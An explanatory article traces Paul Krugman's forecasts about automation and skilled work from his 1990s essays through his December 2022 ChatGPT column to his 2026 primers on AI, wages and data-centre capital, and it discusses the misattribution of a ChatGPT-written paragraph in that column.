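# Paul Krugman's December 2022 column on ChatGPT and skilled jobs

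## Krugman's predictions about white-collar work, 1996 to 2017

Paul Krugman is an American economist who made his name with work on international trade and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008. He joined The New York Times as a columnist on January 2, 2000, according to TheWrap, and left in December 2024, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025). He now writes on Substack, a newsletter platform.

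In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Krugman asked in the Times whether machines now threatened the jobs of educated workers. He had predicted something similar in the 1990s, when most people who thought about computers and work expected educated workers to fare better than others.

### Minds, hands and the college premium

People usually believed that computers help those who work with their minds and hurt those who work with their hands. Economists had a more careful version of this idea called skill-biased technological change, which is technical progress that raises demand for educated workers relative to less educated ones. They measured it mainly by the college wage premium, or how much more workers with a college degree earn than those with only a high school diploma.

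Krugman accepted this as an account of the recent past. In *Technology's Revenge*, an essay for the Wilson Quarterly, Krugman (1994) reported that a young American man with a degree and five years on the job earned 30 percent more than his high school counterpart in 1979 and 74 percent more in 1989. A premium can rise because graduates are scarce, so the increase alone is weak evidence that technology raised demand for them. But if technology had not changed, employers should have responded to the higher cost of graduates by employing fewer of them. Instead, employers across the board raised the average skill level of their staff. Since both the price of skilled workers and their use rose, demand for them had probably increased.

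Krugman doubted that this would last. Machines had devalued training before. Weaving on a hand loom took skill, but almost anybody could learn to tend a power loom. He saw no reason why technology couldn't be "college-education saving". Software might replace most tax lawyers, while gardeners and house cleaners stayed in work and were well paid. He compared the professions that had prospered since the 1970s to the weavers of the early 19th century, whose incomes soared when machines took over spinning and crashed when machines took over weaving. In 1994 he thought this prospect was mostly good news. If computers made rare talents cheap and left common human abilities scarce, the result would be a "golden age of equality".

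### "White Collars Turn Blue"

Two years later, the Times asked Krugman and others to write for its magazine's centennial issue as if looking back from 2096. His contribution, *White Collars Turn Blue*, is humorous but also makes an argument. Its narrator works days in a veterinary clinic and would love to be a full-time economist.

Krugman's narrator argues that when an economy gets extremely good at producing something, that thing becomes cheap and fewer people make a living from it. America grew food so efficiently in the late 20th century that it had hardly any farmers. The narrator reports that by the late 21st century, the country likewise processes routine information so efficiently that the traditional white-collar worker has virtually disappeared.

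This argument leaves out how much demand grows as prices fall. Cheaper food means fewer farmers only because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. If software lets a lawyer handle twice as many cases and clients bring 50% more, the work needs 25% fewer lawyers. If clients bring three times as many cases, it needs 50% more lawyers. Krugman's partial answer was that consumers ultimately want tangible goods. Billions of newly prosperous families in poor countries would want houses, cars and meat, and would have little interest in "pretty graphics on the Internet". This assumes that demand for information is limited, as demand for food is, but he gave no figures to support it.

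Krugman argued that computers are good at analyzing symbols and bad at dealing with the mess of the physical world. He drew on Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who had remarked that common sense is more intricate than most of the technical expertise people admire. The 1994 essay includes Minsky's evidence. A program solved hard problems in mathematical logic in 1956, and another solved college-level calculus problems in 1961, but researchers couldn't build a robot that stacked children's blocks until the 1970s. That is why there are "still no robot plumbers" in the 2096 Krugman describes. Symbols are also easy to send over long distances, so an analyst in Asmara or La Paz can do the work of one in Boston for a fraction of the cost, and office workers face foreign competition that plumbers don't.

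Krugman predicted that college enrollment would fall by almost two-thirds from its peak around 2000. People with six or twelve months of training in carpentry, "paranursing" or household maintenance would earn nearly as much as those with a master's degree and more than those with a Ph.D. Harvard would go back to being a place where the children of the rich make friends with one another. Krugman thought the signs were already visible in 1996, in the panic over corporate "downsizing". Americans were not losing jobs at an unusual rate by historical standards, but companies were now firing college graduates in large numbers while skilled machinists were in demand.

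These predictions assumed that artificial intelligence, a field that in the narrator's words "went from defeat to defeat", would keep failing at common sense for another hundred years. Under that assumption plumbers' jobs are safe, but many office jobs should be too, since much office work takes common sense. Krugman never fully explained why the traditional white-collar worker should vanish if machines still lacked it. His argument depends heavily on the word "routine", which he left undefined in 1996.

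### Legal software and routine tasks

The definition came from three other economists, Autor, Levy and Murnane. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. The category includes both mental and manual work, such as bookkeeping and fitting windshields on an assembly line. It excludes driving through city traffic, because nobody could write down the rules.

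Krugman wrote about this in March 2011. That week The New York Times' *Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software* (2011) had described software for legal discovery, which means finding the documents relevant to a lawsuit. In a 1978 case, television studios had spent more than $2.2 million, much of it on lawyers and paralegals, to examine six million documents. In January 2011, a software firm helped analyze 1.5 million documents for under $100,000. The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to less than 7 cents, before adjusting for inflation, which had more than tripled consumer prices in between.

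Krugman (2011), in *Falling Demand for Brains?*, called the report "fairly scary". In that blog post, which Truthout reprinted as *The Value of an Educated Mind in a High-Tech World*, he looked back at the magazine piece, recalled being the only contributor who had obeyed the instructions, and asked whether its prediction was starting to come true. He noted that the college premium had stalled after its long rise. He also mentioned the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He wrote that they were skilled artisans, not the poorest of the poor, and that new technology had suddenly devalued their skills.

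A day later, Krugman (2011), in *Degrees and Dollars*, disputed President Obama's recent statement that more good news on jobs would require more investment in education. Krugman wrote that since about 1990 both high-wage and low-wage employment had grown quickly while the middle lagged, and that growth in many high-wage occupations had since slowed too. He explained this with the routine-task account. Factory production workers were down to about 6 percent of employment, and most of the manual work left in America, such as cleaning buildings, would be hard to automate for a long time. A lot of well-paid office work, however, followed rules, and computers were already doing legal research. He added that, according to research by his Princeton colleagues Alan Blinder and Alan Krueger, the jobs of highly educated workers were if anything easier to send abroad than those of less educated workers.

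Krugman took only half of the theory, though. Autor and colleagues held that computers replace people in routine tasks and also make people more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving problems or persuading a client. In their model, output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labor, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labor and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C simply add together, so a computer can stand in for a routine worker, and the wage for routine work can't stay above the price of the computing that would do the same job. N multiplies the rest. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, each hour of nonroutine labor has more routine input to work with, and the wage for nonroutine work rises. Educated workers have an advantage at nonroutine work, so on balance they gain. The three economists estimated that their model could explain 60 percent of the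 shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. They even used legal research as an example of the benefit: thorough computer searches make it better.

So for the years its inventors studied, the theory Krugman cited had pointed the other way. That doesn't refute him, since software might later reach tasks that graduates used to do, and there was some evidence that the pattern had changed. Fabius Maximus (2011), a blog, quotes another Krugman post from that weekend, about a study by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor that ranked 318 occupations by their average wage in 1980. In the 1980s the better-paid occupations gained share of employment. Between 1999 and 2007, growth was concentrated in the worst-paid three-tenths, and the top tenth's share hardly grew. Krugman read this as the hollowing-out moving up the skill scale. The change fits his account, but it would also fit offshoring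 or some other drag on demand for graduates, and employment shares aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, disputed even the starting point. *Are Too Many Young People Going to College?* (Becker 2011) argued that if software were replacing graduates on a large scale, their earnings should already have begun to fall relative to everyone else's. By his figures, graduates' earnings premium had risen from about 35 percent in 1980 to about 55 percent in 2009, even as their share of the labor force grew. Those two endpoints don't show whether the rise stopped in between, which was all Krugman had claimed, and his figures were for men working full time. But Becker also cited his research with two colleagues as evidence that the premium kept rising in the 2000s. On either reading, graduates still earned far more than other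 workers, and Krugman could point at most to a slowdown in the premium's growth rather than the collapse his 1996 forecast required.

### Farms and offices

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed the farming analogy. In Language Log's *Intellectual automation* (2011), he wrote that a bushel of wheat is the same however the farmer grows it, so better methods mean fewer farmers. Agriculture's share of the American workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 1.9 percent in 2000. Lawyers and other office workers produce something more abstract, which changes as their tools improve. Office routines had changed at least as much as farm routines over the century, yet Liberman thought the proportion of people working in offices had risen. He gave an example from his own field. Dozens of 13th-century monks spent years making the first concordance of the Latin Bible. A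 beginning programming student can now produce one as homework, and there are more jobs for computational linguists as a result.

One of his readers added that much office work is competitive. A company that once sent out a mimeographed flier now needs a glossy brochure because its rivals have one, so the time that better tools save goes into competing with them.

This is a good objection. It fills the gap in the 1996 argument with an answer that goes against Krugman, that demand for office work had grown along with the ability to do it. Other readers, however, named jobs that had disappeared. Most managers no longer had a secretary. A New York lawyer remembered that in 1993 his firm employed a night shift to mark up the differences between drafts by hand, and no longer did. Liberman's evidence concerns offices as a whole, so it offers little reassurance to someone trained for one kind of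 office work. He also allowed that the overall pattern might change at some point.

### Unions, health care and Steven Landsburg

Krugman concluded in *Degrees and Dollars* that if education could no longer create a broad middle class, the country would have to build one directly. It would have to restore the bargaining power that workers had lost over 30 years and guarantee everyone the essentials, above all health care.

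Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, nominated this column as Krugman's most incoherent ever in *How's That Again?* on The Big Questions. He granted that its basic thesis was interesting. But he argued that if computers do routine work better, people need to innovate, and he couldn't see how unions or universal health care would encourage that. He added that a country can't redistribute more than it produces, and that if old skills are no longer productive, incomes must fall until people learn new ones.

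His commenters saw the weakness in this argument. A firm replaces a worker with a program because the program is cheaper, so total output rises even as the worker's skill loses value, and there is more to share out. Landsburg was more convincing when he argued that the routine-task theory gives no reason to support unions. Krugman's support for them rested on a separate premise, that he wanted prosperity widely shared. Richard Posner, a federal judge who blogged with Becker, added that unions speed up automation by making labor more expensive relative to machines. This objection has some force, because the theory is about employers choosing between a person and a program. The case for guaranteed health care is stronger, because such care doesn't make hiring more expensive unless employers have to pay for it.

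### Capital enters the story

In 2011 Krugman had said little about who keeps the savings when software replaces a lawyer. He took up that question in *Rise of the Robots* (Krugman, 2012), a blog post of December 8 that introduced his readers to capital-biased technological change. This is technical progress that raises demand for capital and, other things equal, lowers demand for labor. He wrote that the college premium hadn't risen for a while and that income had been moving from workers in general to the owners of capital.

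He admitted he had missed this. In the 1994 essay he had described how early industrial machinery used much capital and little labor, which probably held real wages flat for some fifty years while property owners grew rich. But he had set that precedent aside because the gains in the 1990s seemed to be going to the highly skilled. If the gains now went to capital, more education wouldn't do much about inequality, and the most important asset a person could have might be, in his words, "lots of assets inherited from your parents".

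It is unclear whether technology caused the fall in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In *Robots and robber barons*, Krugman (2012) offered a rival explanation, that big companies use monopoly power to raise prices and keep the proceeds, but he said he didn't know how much either one explained. Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012), a digest from a Brussels think tank, describes a puzzle that favors the monopoly explanation. If new machines had made capital so productive, firms should have been bidding up interest rates to borrow money for more of them, yet real rates were falling. Monopoly can produce high profits and weak investment together, since a dominant firm that expands drives down its own prices. Dean Baker argued in CEPR's *More on Capital-Biased Technological Change* (2012) that technology can't move income from labor to capital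 by itself, because laws and norms decide who receives it. If monopolies could have caused the fall in the labor share, it is weak evidence for Krugman's forecast that machines would replace educated people.

By the following summer, Krugman sounded more certain. In *Sympathy for the Luddites*, Krugman (2013) began with the cloth workers of Leeds, who in 1786, a generation before the Luddites, petitioned against machines that did the work of skilled men. Krugman thought they were right to ask how those men would feed their families and who would support them while they learned another trade. Mechanization raised living standards in Britain, but only after a couple of generations. He added that modern graduates could also ask what would happen to them if the economy no longer wanted the skills they had gone deep into debt to acquire. He now believed that highly educated workers were as likely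 as anyone else to lose their jobs to machines.

Krugman expanded his remedy accordingly, calling for a safety net that guaranteed a minimum income as well as health care, with much of the money coming from taxes on profits or investment income. This answers Landsburg better than Krugman's 2011 response did. If machines raise output and the gains go to their owners, taxing those gains can support the people who lost out, even if they can't bargain with employers who no longer need them. This argument assumes that machines caused labor's share of income to fall. If the cause was something else, a minimum income might still be worth having, but Krugman would need a different argument for it.

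### The 1996 forecast, twenty years on

Krugman reviewed his 1996 predictions in "Maid in America", a blog post of February 24, 2017. The Truth About Nursing's *Paul Krugman says nursing is "menial," not "cognitive," in blog post* (2017) quotes the main passage. He recalled arguing that "menial" work in the physical world, such as that of gardeners, maids and nurses, would survive while quite a few college-level jobs disappeared. He conceded that large collections of data had produced "something that looks like artificial intelligence" faster than he had expected, and that self-driving cars were much closer than he would have thought. (In 2011 he had listed truck drivers among the workers whose jobs would tend to grow.) Even so, he held that the point about the relative displacement of cognitive and manual jobs "seems to stand".

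After about twenty letters from nurses and their supporters, Krugman apologized for the word "menial" and said he might have meant "manual", which he admitted was wrong too. Nurses train for years, calculate drug doses and watch for subtle signs that a patient is getting worse, but they also work with their hands, so they don't fit clearly into his contrast between cognitive and manual jobs. If nursing is hard to automate, the reason may be its physical work or the judgment it requires, and only the first would support his forecast.

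In extracts from the post in *Should-Read* (DeLong, 2017), Krugman also found it peculiar that people were worrying about robots taking all the jobs while complaining that productivity growth had stalled. Machines that replace workers on a large scale should raise output per worker quickly, and that wasn't happening. He left this difficulty open. Two years later, in *Don't Blame Robots for Low Wages* (Krugman, 2019), he scolded progressives for assuming that machines were taking away the good jobs.

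## What the December 2022 column argued

Krugman (2022) returned to the subject on December 6, 2022, in *Does ChatGPT Mean Robots Are Coming For the Skilled Jobs?* He expected no overall loss of jobs, but he thought machines might now take over a good deal of educated people's work, and he closed with a warning about those workers' pay.

### Ricardo, Vonnegut and the coal miners

Krugman began by pointing out that the worry about machines hurting workers is old. In 1821 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he tried to show that the machines of the early Industrial Revolution could hurt workers, at least at first. Krugman later explained in *Technology and Jobs* (2025) that Ricardo had previously argued that inventions that raise productivity would almost surely benefit most workers. Krugman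 thinks Ricardo was too pessimistic about the very long run but may have been right about the early 19th century.

Krugman's other example was *Player Piano*, Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel about a near-future America in which automation has eliminated most employment. *"Player Piano" (Revisited) in the Age of AI*, a 2023 blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, quotes the novel's hero, an engineer, who says the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. He guesses that a third would devalue "the real brainwork", and hopes he won't be around to see it. The novel therefore fits the column better than Krugman let on, since Vonnegut had imagined seventy years earlier what Krugman went on to describe as possibly new.

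Krugman thought the evidence so far was clear for the economy as a whole. American workers were almost five times as productive as in the early postwar years, he wrote, but unemployment had shown no long-term upward trend. The productivity figure is plausible. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *America's Dynamic Workforce* (2008), the official Bureau of Labor Statistics measure of output per hour tripled between 1954 and 2007 alone.

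The unemployment rate understates joblessness because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Planetizen's *Big Cities Aren't as Bad as People Think* summarizes an earlier column in which Krugman described an arc of the country from Louisiana to Michigan where alarmingly many men in their prime working years had no job. Still, output per worker multiplied without anything like the mass joblessness in Vonnegut's novel, which is enough to support this part of the argument.

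Particular occupations can still lose many jobs, and Krugman's example was coal mining. Half a million Americans worked in coal mining in 1948. Most of those jobs had gone by the early 21st century, even though the country was producing more coal, because strip mining and mountaintop removal (blasting away the top of a mountain to reach the coal) needed far fewer workers. By his account, production began to fall sharply only about 15 years before the column, as natural gas and then renewable energy replaced coal.

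Krugman had already used the example of coal mining in *Manufacturing ain't great again. Why?* (2019), which blamed the same technologies, along with competition from natural gas, for the decline of coal country that President Trump had promised to reverse. The 2022 column focused more on the miners. It argued that new jobs generally replace old ones, but they may be in other places, the workers' skills may lose their value, and whole communities can break down. Coal mining is the only occupation whose decline the column traced, and it is an imperfect guide to office work. A paralegal who loses a job in Chicago has other employers nearby, while a miner in a coal town may not. Moving doesn't help either of them if no employer anywhere wants their skills.

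### "Machines replaced muscles"

Krugman then suggested that something new might be happening, and that machines might be able to take over a large part of knowledge work as well as manual labor. In the past, he wrote, technology had mostly replaced manual labor: "Machines replaced muscles." Industrial robots took over routine assembly-line work, while demand for knowledge workers kept growing. He credited that term to the management consultant Peter Drucker, who coined it in 1959 for people engaged in nonrepetitive problem solving.

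This history is oversimplified. According to Autor (2024), computers also automated a wide range of middle-skill jobs, both clerical and administrative work and blue-collar production work. Clerical jobs such as typing didn't depend on physical strength. Krugman's claim about growing demand for knowledge workers can still be true, because most of these people did much repetitive work and weren't knowledge workers in Drucker's sense.

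Autor also attributes that growth to computers making information cheap. Information is only an input to decisions, he argues, so the people who made the decisions, typically graduates, gained power and resources. In 1996 Krugman had expected nearly the opposite, that cheap information would ruin the people who handled it. If Autor is right, a machine that only supplies more information should keep helping graduates, while one that could exercise judgment would be a greater threat to them.

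Krugman's evidence that such machines had arrived was thin. He described ChatGPT's answers as "startlingly clear" and said they even seemed well-informed. A colleague had asked it for a sonnet analyzing secular stagnation, the idea that an economy can get stuck in a long period of weak demand, but Krugman treated this as fun and moved on to uses that might be economically valuable. His example was machine translation, which is much older than ChatGPT. He retold the apocryphal story of a program that translated "the spirit was willing, but the flesh was weak" into Russian and back, and produced a sentence about good vodka and spoiled meat. He wrote that translation programs were now adequate for many purposes, and that the same was true in many fields. He didn't name the fields, or say how many translators still had work or what they earned.

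Krugman expected some readers to object that what ChatGPT does isn't really intelligence. He conceded that it might be a long time before machines could be truly creative or offer deep insight, but he questioned how much of what people do is creative or insightful. He doubted that even much of what academic journals publish would qualify. He concluded that "quite a few knowledge jobs may be eminently replaceable."

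This answers the objection, since a program doesn't have to be brilliant to compete with workers who mostly aren't brilliant either. But the conclusion about jobs needs more support. A translator of contracts may do nothing creative all week and still be hard to replace, because someone has to notice when a clause is mistranslated and answer for the mistake. Krugman had shown that software could do some tasks adequately, but most jobs combine several tasks, and he never said how many of them a machine must take over before an employer can do without the person. Anu Madgavkar of the McKinsey Global Institute made a similar point to Mok and Zinkula early in 2023, in *ChatGPT may be coming for our jobs*. She thought people should see these programs as productivity tools, since someone still had to use judgment to catch errors and bias.

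### The paragraph ChatGPT wrote

Krugman next asked what this would mean for the economy. The next paragraph, written in a different style, began with the claim that it was difficult to predict exactly how AI would "impact" the demand for knowledge workers. In some cases AI might perform tasks such as data analysis, research and report writing more efficiently than humans, which could reduce the need for some of these workers. It might also create new jobs for them, particularly in developing AI.

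Krugman then admitted that ChatGPT had written the paragraph, in answer to the question "How will AI affect the demand for knowledge workers?" He said the use of "impact" as a verb gave it away, at least to him, because he still refuses to use the word that way. He thought the paragraph was arguably better than what many humans would have written.

Some readers missed the admission that ChatGPT wrote the paragraph. The next day, Owen Gray's blog post *Workers and Robots* (2022) presented all of it as part of Krugman's answer and left out the sentence that says who wrote it. Early in 2023, Mok and Zinkula made the same mistake in Business Insider. They reported Krugman as saying that ChatGPT might do tasks like reporting and writing "more efficiently than humans", a phrase that appears only in the chatbot's paragraph. They also changed ChatGPT's "report writing" to reporting and writing, which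 sounds like journalism in a passage about threatened media jobs. Business Insider's *Don't expect ChatGPT to transform the US economy in the next decade* (2023) repeated the line that April, and *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman says ChatGPT won't revolutionize US economy in next decade*, an article on the Inquirer's American site, gave it without the quotation marks. Editors could have prevented some of this by putting the chatbot's paragraph in quotation marks, as Jordan News did in *Does ChatGPT mean robots are coming for skilled jobs?*, its reprint of the column.

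People have mistaken ChatGPT's paragraph in the column for Krugman's own writing, which matters mainly because it confuses the record of what he predicted. ChatGPT wrote the column's only list of threatened office tasks and its only suggestion that AI might create new jobs for knowledge workers. The mix-up is weak evidence for Krugman's argument, because the paragraph makes few firm claims and appeared under his name.

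Krugman's one complaint about the content was that ChatGPT hadn't explained why "we should, overall, expect no impact on aggregate employment", the total number of people with jobs. He didn't explain it either. He had described what happened after earlier inventions and left his readers to assume that the pattern would hold. In an earlier essay, Autor gives the usual reasons. Automation replaces some labor, but it also makes the remaining work more productive and raises output in ways that increase the demand for labor. A company that spends less on translation, for example, can lower its prices or pay its owners more, and whoever ends up with the money spends it on things that other people make. This is a reason to expect new jobs somewhere, but not necessarily jobs that a former translator would like.

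### How pay can fall without job losses

Krugman said even less about pay. He mentioned in passing that workers may find their skills devalued, and returned to the subject only at the end. He wrote that productivity gains would make society richer in the long run. But he added, echoing the economist John Maynard Keynes, that in the long run we are all dead, and that before then some of us may be "either unemployed or earning far less than we expected, given our expensive education." He gave no figure or date and didn't say what would push pay down.

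Forecasts of full employment and of much lower pay for some graduates can both be right, as an invented example (not Krugman's) shows. Suppose that 100 analysts write reports for a living, and AI doubles the number each can write. Labor is the only cost, and firms compete, so the price of a report equals the wages that go into it. The effect on the analysts depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. For simplicity, e is the same at every price.

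Start with the case where pay doesn't change, because analysts can earn the same in some other occupation and would leave if it fell. Each report now takes half the labor, so its price halves and clients buy 2^e times as many. Each analyst writes twice as many, so the number of jobs changes by a factor of 2^e / 2. With A for the increase in output per analyst (here A = 2), the general formula is

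jobs after ÷ jobs before = A^(e−1)

Now suppose instead that all 100 stay, because they have spent years training for this and can't easily do anything else. They write twice as many reports, and clients will buy them all only if the price falls to 2^(−1/e) of what it was. Each analyst sells twice as many reports at the lower price, so

pay after ÷ pay before = A^(1−1/e)

| Price elasticity (e) | Analysts employed if pay is fixed | Pay if all 100 stay |
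|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | falls by half |
| 1 | 100 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 141 | rises 26% |
| 2 | 200 | rises 41% |

When e is 0.5 and everyone stays, no analyst is out of work, but they all lose half their pay. When pay is fixed, 29 of them leave, and if they all find other jobs, aggregate employment doesn't change either. Most occupations would fall between these extremes. If each one percent cut in pay drives out about one percent of the analysts, employment and pay both drop by about 21 percent.

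The same arithmetic helps explain the coal example. Americans used more coal as mining became more efficient, but output per miner grew much faster than total output, so mining employment fell. Krugman gave no estimate of e for office work in 2022 or in 1996. Without one, nobody can turn his closing remark into a forecast, or even say whether the typical knowledge worker should expect to lose.

Pay can also fall because more people become able to do the work. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that an economist had likened ChatGPT to Uber's disruption of the taxi industry and thought it could lower wages. Uber brought in many new drivers, and AI might bring in new analysts if it lets people with less training write decent reports. When e is 2, the original 100 analysts gain 41 percent as long as nobody joins them. If the number of analysts also doubles, the gain disappears. The people who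 paid for the expensive education are then no better off than before, even though employment in the occupation has grown strongly.

The example assumes that AI costs nothing and that every report still needs an analyst. If the software is expensive, its owners take part of what clients pay. And if it can write an equally good report by itself, as "eminently replaceable" suggests, an analyst can't charge more than the software costs, whatever the elasticity. Krugman wrote about replaceable jobs and productivity gains in separate paragraphs, but pay can fall much further when software can replace workers than when it only makes them more productive.

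*Player Piano* has a scene about society getting richer. AEI describes a play that the engineers put on each year, in which a former machinist's weekly pay has dropped from $145 to $30. The winning reply is that he never had a 28-inch television when he was earning well, because only the rich had them. Cheap goods do make up for some lost pay, but they help an analyst less if it is mainly reports that have become cheap.

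### The predictions he didn't mention

Krugman had been predicting trouble for educated workers since the 1990s, but the column, as reprinted in newspapers from Virginia to Jordan, doesn't mention "White Collars Turn Blue" or the pieces that followed it. He refers to his past views only once, when he writes that many people, "myself included", have said that we are increasingly becoming a knowledge economy.

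Krugman's recent columns had treated the knowledge economy as a fact about the present and educated workers as benefiting from it. Bownds (2021), in *Two Americas*, quotes an August 2021 column in which Krugman wrote that America had "become a knowledge economy" whose firms want to be where educated workers already live. The column's main complaint, according to Picciano's *Paul Krugman on the Gentrification of Blue America!*, was that these prosperous places build too little housing. In 2018, according to Raw Story (2018), Krugman had used the same idea to explain why Amazon chose Queens and Arlington for its new headquarters and why rural Trump voters felt left behind.

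In 1996 Krugman had made fun of the idea of a knowledge economy. His narrator in The New York Times Magazine reports that "instead of becoming a Knowledge Economy we have become a Celebrity Economy." In his account, anyone can copy software, concerts and films for free, so their creators have to make money from the fame the copies bring them.

His suggestion that the threat might be new is harder to reconcile with his earlier statements. *Degrees Don't Always Equal Dollars* (2011), a union's reprint of Krugman's *Degrees and Dollars*, called the idea that technology eliminates only menial jobs "decades out of date". *The Evolution of Human Capital*, also by Krugman, said the long period when technology and trade seemed to undermine only manual labor appeared to be over. In December 2012 he repeated the examples of translation and legal research from *Race Against the Machine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson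 and Andrew McAfee, and remarked that many of the jobs machines were displacing were high-skill and high-wage. Ten years later, translation was his main example of what might be new. In a 2013 Marketplace interview, *Paul Krugman on tech's great divergence*, he also said that technology no longer called for people with college degrees and now called for machines instead of people.

Krugman did not return to his 1996 essay in the column, though he had done so in a 2011 post that Truthout reprinted and again in 2017. ChatGPT was a better occasion to revisit it than either of those.

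The claim that something new was happening can be defended on grounds Krugman didn't use. In 2011 he thought computers endangered office work that follows explicit rules. Nobody can write down the rules for a good essay, but ChatGPT could produce a passable one. *The Economics of AI*, a post from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business written at the start of 2023, explicitly says that economists must abandon the idea that automation affects only routine jobs. Krugman came close to this point when he quoted Drucker on nonrepetitive problem solving, which is roughly what the routine-task theory had treated as safe. But he contrasted the new machines with ones that replaced muscles, when the useful contrast was with ones that replaced routine work. Anyone who read only this column would think computers had never threatened office work before.

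Krugman did not propose a remedy in the column, though he had when he raised the same worry in 2011 and 2013. One reader of *Workers and Robots* wanted companies that automate to pay tax on the gains and, if they cut their workforce, to cover the social cost. Gray agreed that a portion of profits should fund the transition.

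## How Krugman revised his view, 2023 to 2026

The December 2022 column gave no date for its warning. Krugman gave a rough one in a March 2023 column, which Business Insider reported the next month. He expected the large economic effects of AI to take longer than many people thought, and he thought it would probably do little to change economic projections for a decade. This forecast was for the economy as a whole, and it did not rule out heavy job losses in a single profession. Coal mining had lost most of its jobs while the national economy kept growing.

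### Forty years for electricity

Economists who expect a delay like this usually point to electricity. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, a conversation with the Financial Times commentator recorded on June 20, 2025, Krugman explained why electricity was slow to change factories. An old factory was a six-story mill with a steam engine in the basement and corridors kept cramped to limit the power lost on the way to the machines. Electric motors let owners spread the work over one floor with wide aisles, but to benefit they had to build a new factory, often in a different place, and reorganize the work. The economic historian Paul David found that businesses took around 40 years to figure this out.

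Because of such a delay, weak productivity figures in the first few years are poor evidence that AI doesn't work. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, describes a "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt AI first divert resources to reorganization and data systems. Their costs can rise and their measured productivity can fall before any gains arrive.

By 2025, though, Krugman doubted that the precedent applied. He told Wolf that "in principle" it should be his view, but that AI was "not that story". Companies were rushing to install AI before anyone had shown that it was useful, and he compared this to the period when firms put "blockchain" in their names to seem modern. Amazon had announced that AI would let it shed many workers, but most of its 1.1 million employees move goods around warehouses, and he couldn't see how something like ChatGPT would replace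 them. Both arguments predict small effects in the near term, but the comparison with electricity implies that large effects will come later, while they may never come if companies are just following a fashion.

### Graduates, tariffs and robot plumbers

In October 2023 Krugman called generative AI souped-up autocorrect and said the same of much skilled work. He repeated both points to Wolf, saying that many people on fairly high salaries do much the same thing. The remark restates his 2022 argument about uncreative knowledge work, so it concerns skilled jobs rather than total employment.

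He also discussed a recent "dramatic fall-off in job opportunities for new college graduates". The advantage of having a degree had been shrinking for years, but this drop was abrupt. He wondered whether the cause was AI or something else, such as the American government "going wild on tariff policy", and concluded that nobody knew. His caution was reasonable, because new graduates have no job to hold on to and so suffer first when employers stop hiring for any reason.

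Krugman still didn't expect mass unemployment. Wolf asked whether machines might leave much of the workforce able to earn little more than subsistence. Krugman thought it was possible but said history suggested otherwise. He guessed that America might now have more yoga instructors than coal miners. He thought robot plumbers were still quite a way off because AI seemed bad at common sense, which was nearly the same point he had made in 1996.

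He even suggested that AI might make incomes more equal. In the 1960s he lived on a street with plumbers and middle managers like his father, and their incomes didn't seem very different. He suggested that people who can deal with the material world might be "appropriately valued again". But the gap can also close because managers earn less, without plumbers earning more.

But he also told Wolf that AI might favor people with a lot of money to invest in physical capital, because it needs giant server farms and huge amounts of power. He didn't develop the idea until sixteen months later.

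### Ricardo's change of mind

On October 19, 2025, Krugman published "Technology and Jobs", one of the long explanatory posts he calls primers. It begins with the 2022 column's question, whether robots will take our jobs, and uses the same examples, Ricardo and *Player Piano*. His view on total employment had not changed since that column. He wrote that predictions of mass unemployment had so far been mostly wrong, "but not always, and not for all workers", and he was skeptical that AI would be the great job-killer.

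He turned to wages the following year. In *The Economics of Technological Change*, a primer published on March 1, Krugman (2026) asked whether workers can lose ground even as their productivity rises. The free opening doesn't answer the question, and the rest is for paying subscribers. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) wrote on June 21 that he had become "somewhat less pessimistic" about capital and labor than he had been a few months before, so his earlier answer was apparently gloomy. But he was also "increasingly concerned" about the reward for many traditionally valuable skills.

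These two opinions are compatible. If AI lets people with less training do work that used to require a degree, graduates' incomes fall relative to other workers', while the division of income between labor and capital may hardly change. The June primer was therefore closer to the 2022 column's warning about expensive educations than anything else he wrote that year, but his reasons are in the subscriber-only part.

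Krugman excused his change of view by pointing to Ricardo's. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that the Industrial Revolution wouldn't hurt workers, but two years later he wrote that their fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". He gave the example of a capitalist who has been spending £13,000 a year on labor and sets half his workers to building a machine. The next year he makes the same profit, but because he has put money into the machine, he has only £5,500 left to spend on labor and has to let some workers go. In modern terms, as Krugman put it, strongly capital-biased technology can drive wages down even as it raises GDP.

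In *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*, Krugman (2026) wrote on September 15 that he still saw little evidence of either massive job losses or soaring productivity. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) had also found "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in data on total output and the labor market.

### Ten million workers

Less than a month later, he had become much more pessimistic about labor as a whole. In his October 11 primer, *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) argued that data centers hurt workers by using up capital that would have employed far more people elsewhere. He said that the scale of AI spending had become more obvious since June, and that he had also changed how he interpreted the data.

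He took the cost of a data center from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia. A March draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, breaks it down for a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power connection $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Krugman wrote that such a campus typically employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. American workers as a whole have about $700,000 of fixed assets each, so

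$8.2 billion ÷ $700,000 ≈ 11,700 jobs

A data center therefore employs only about one percent as many people as the same money would support elsewhere, on average.

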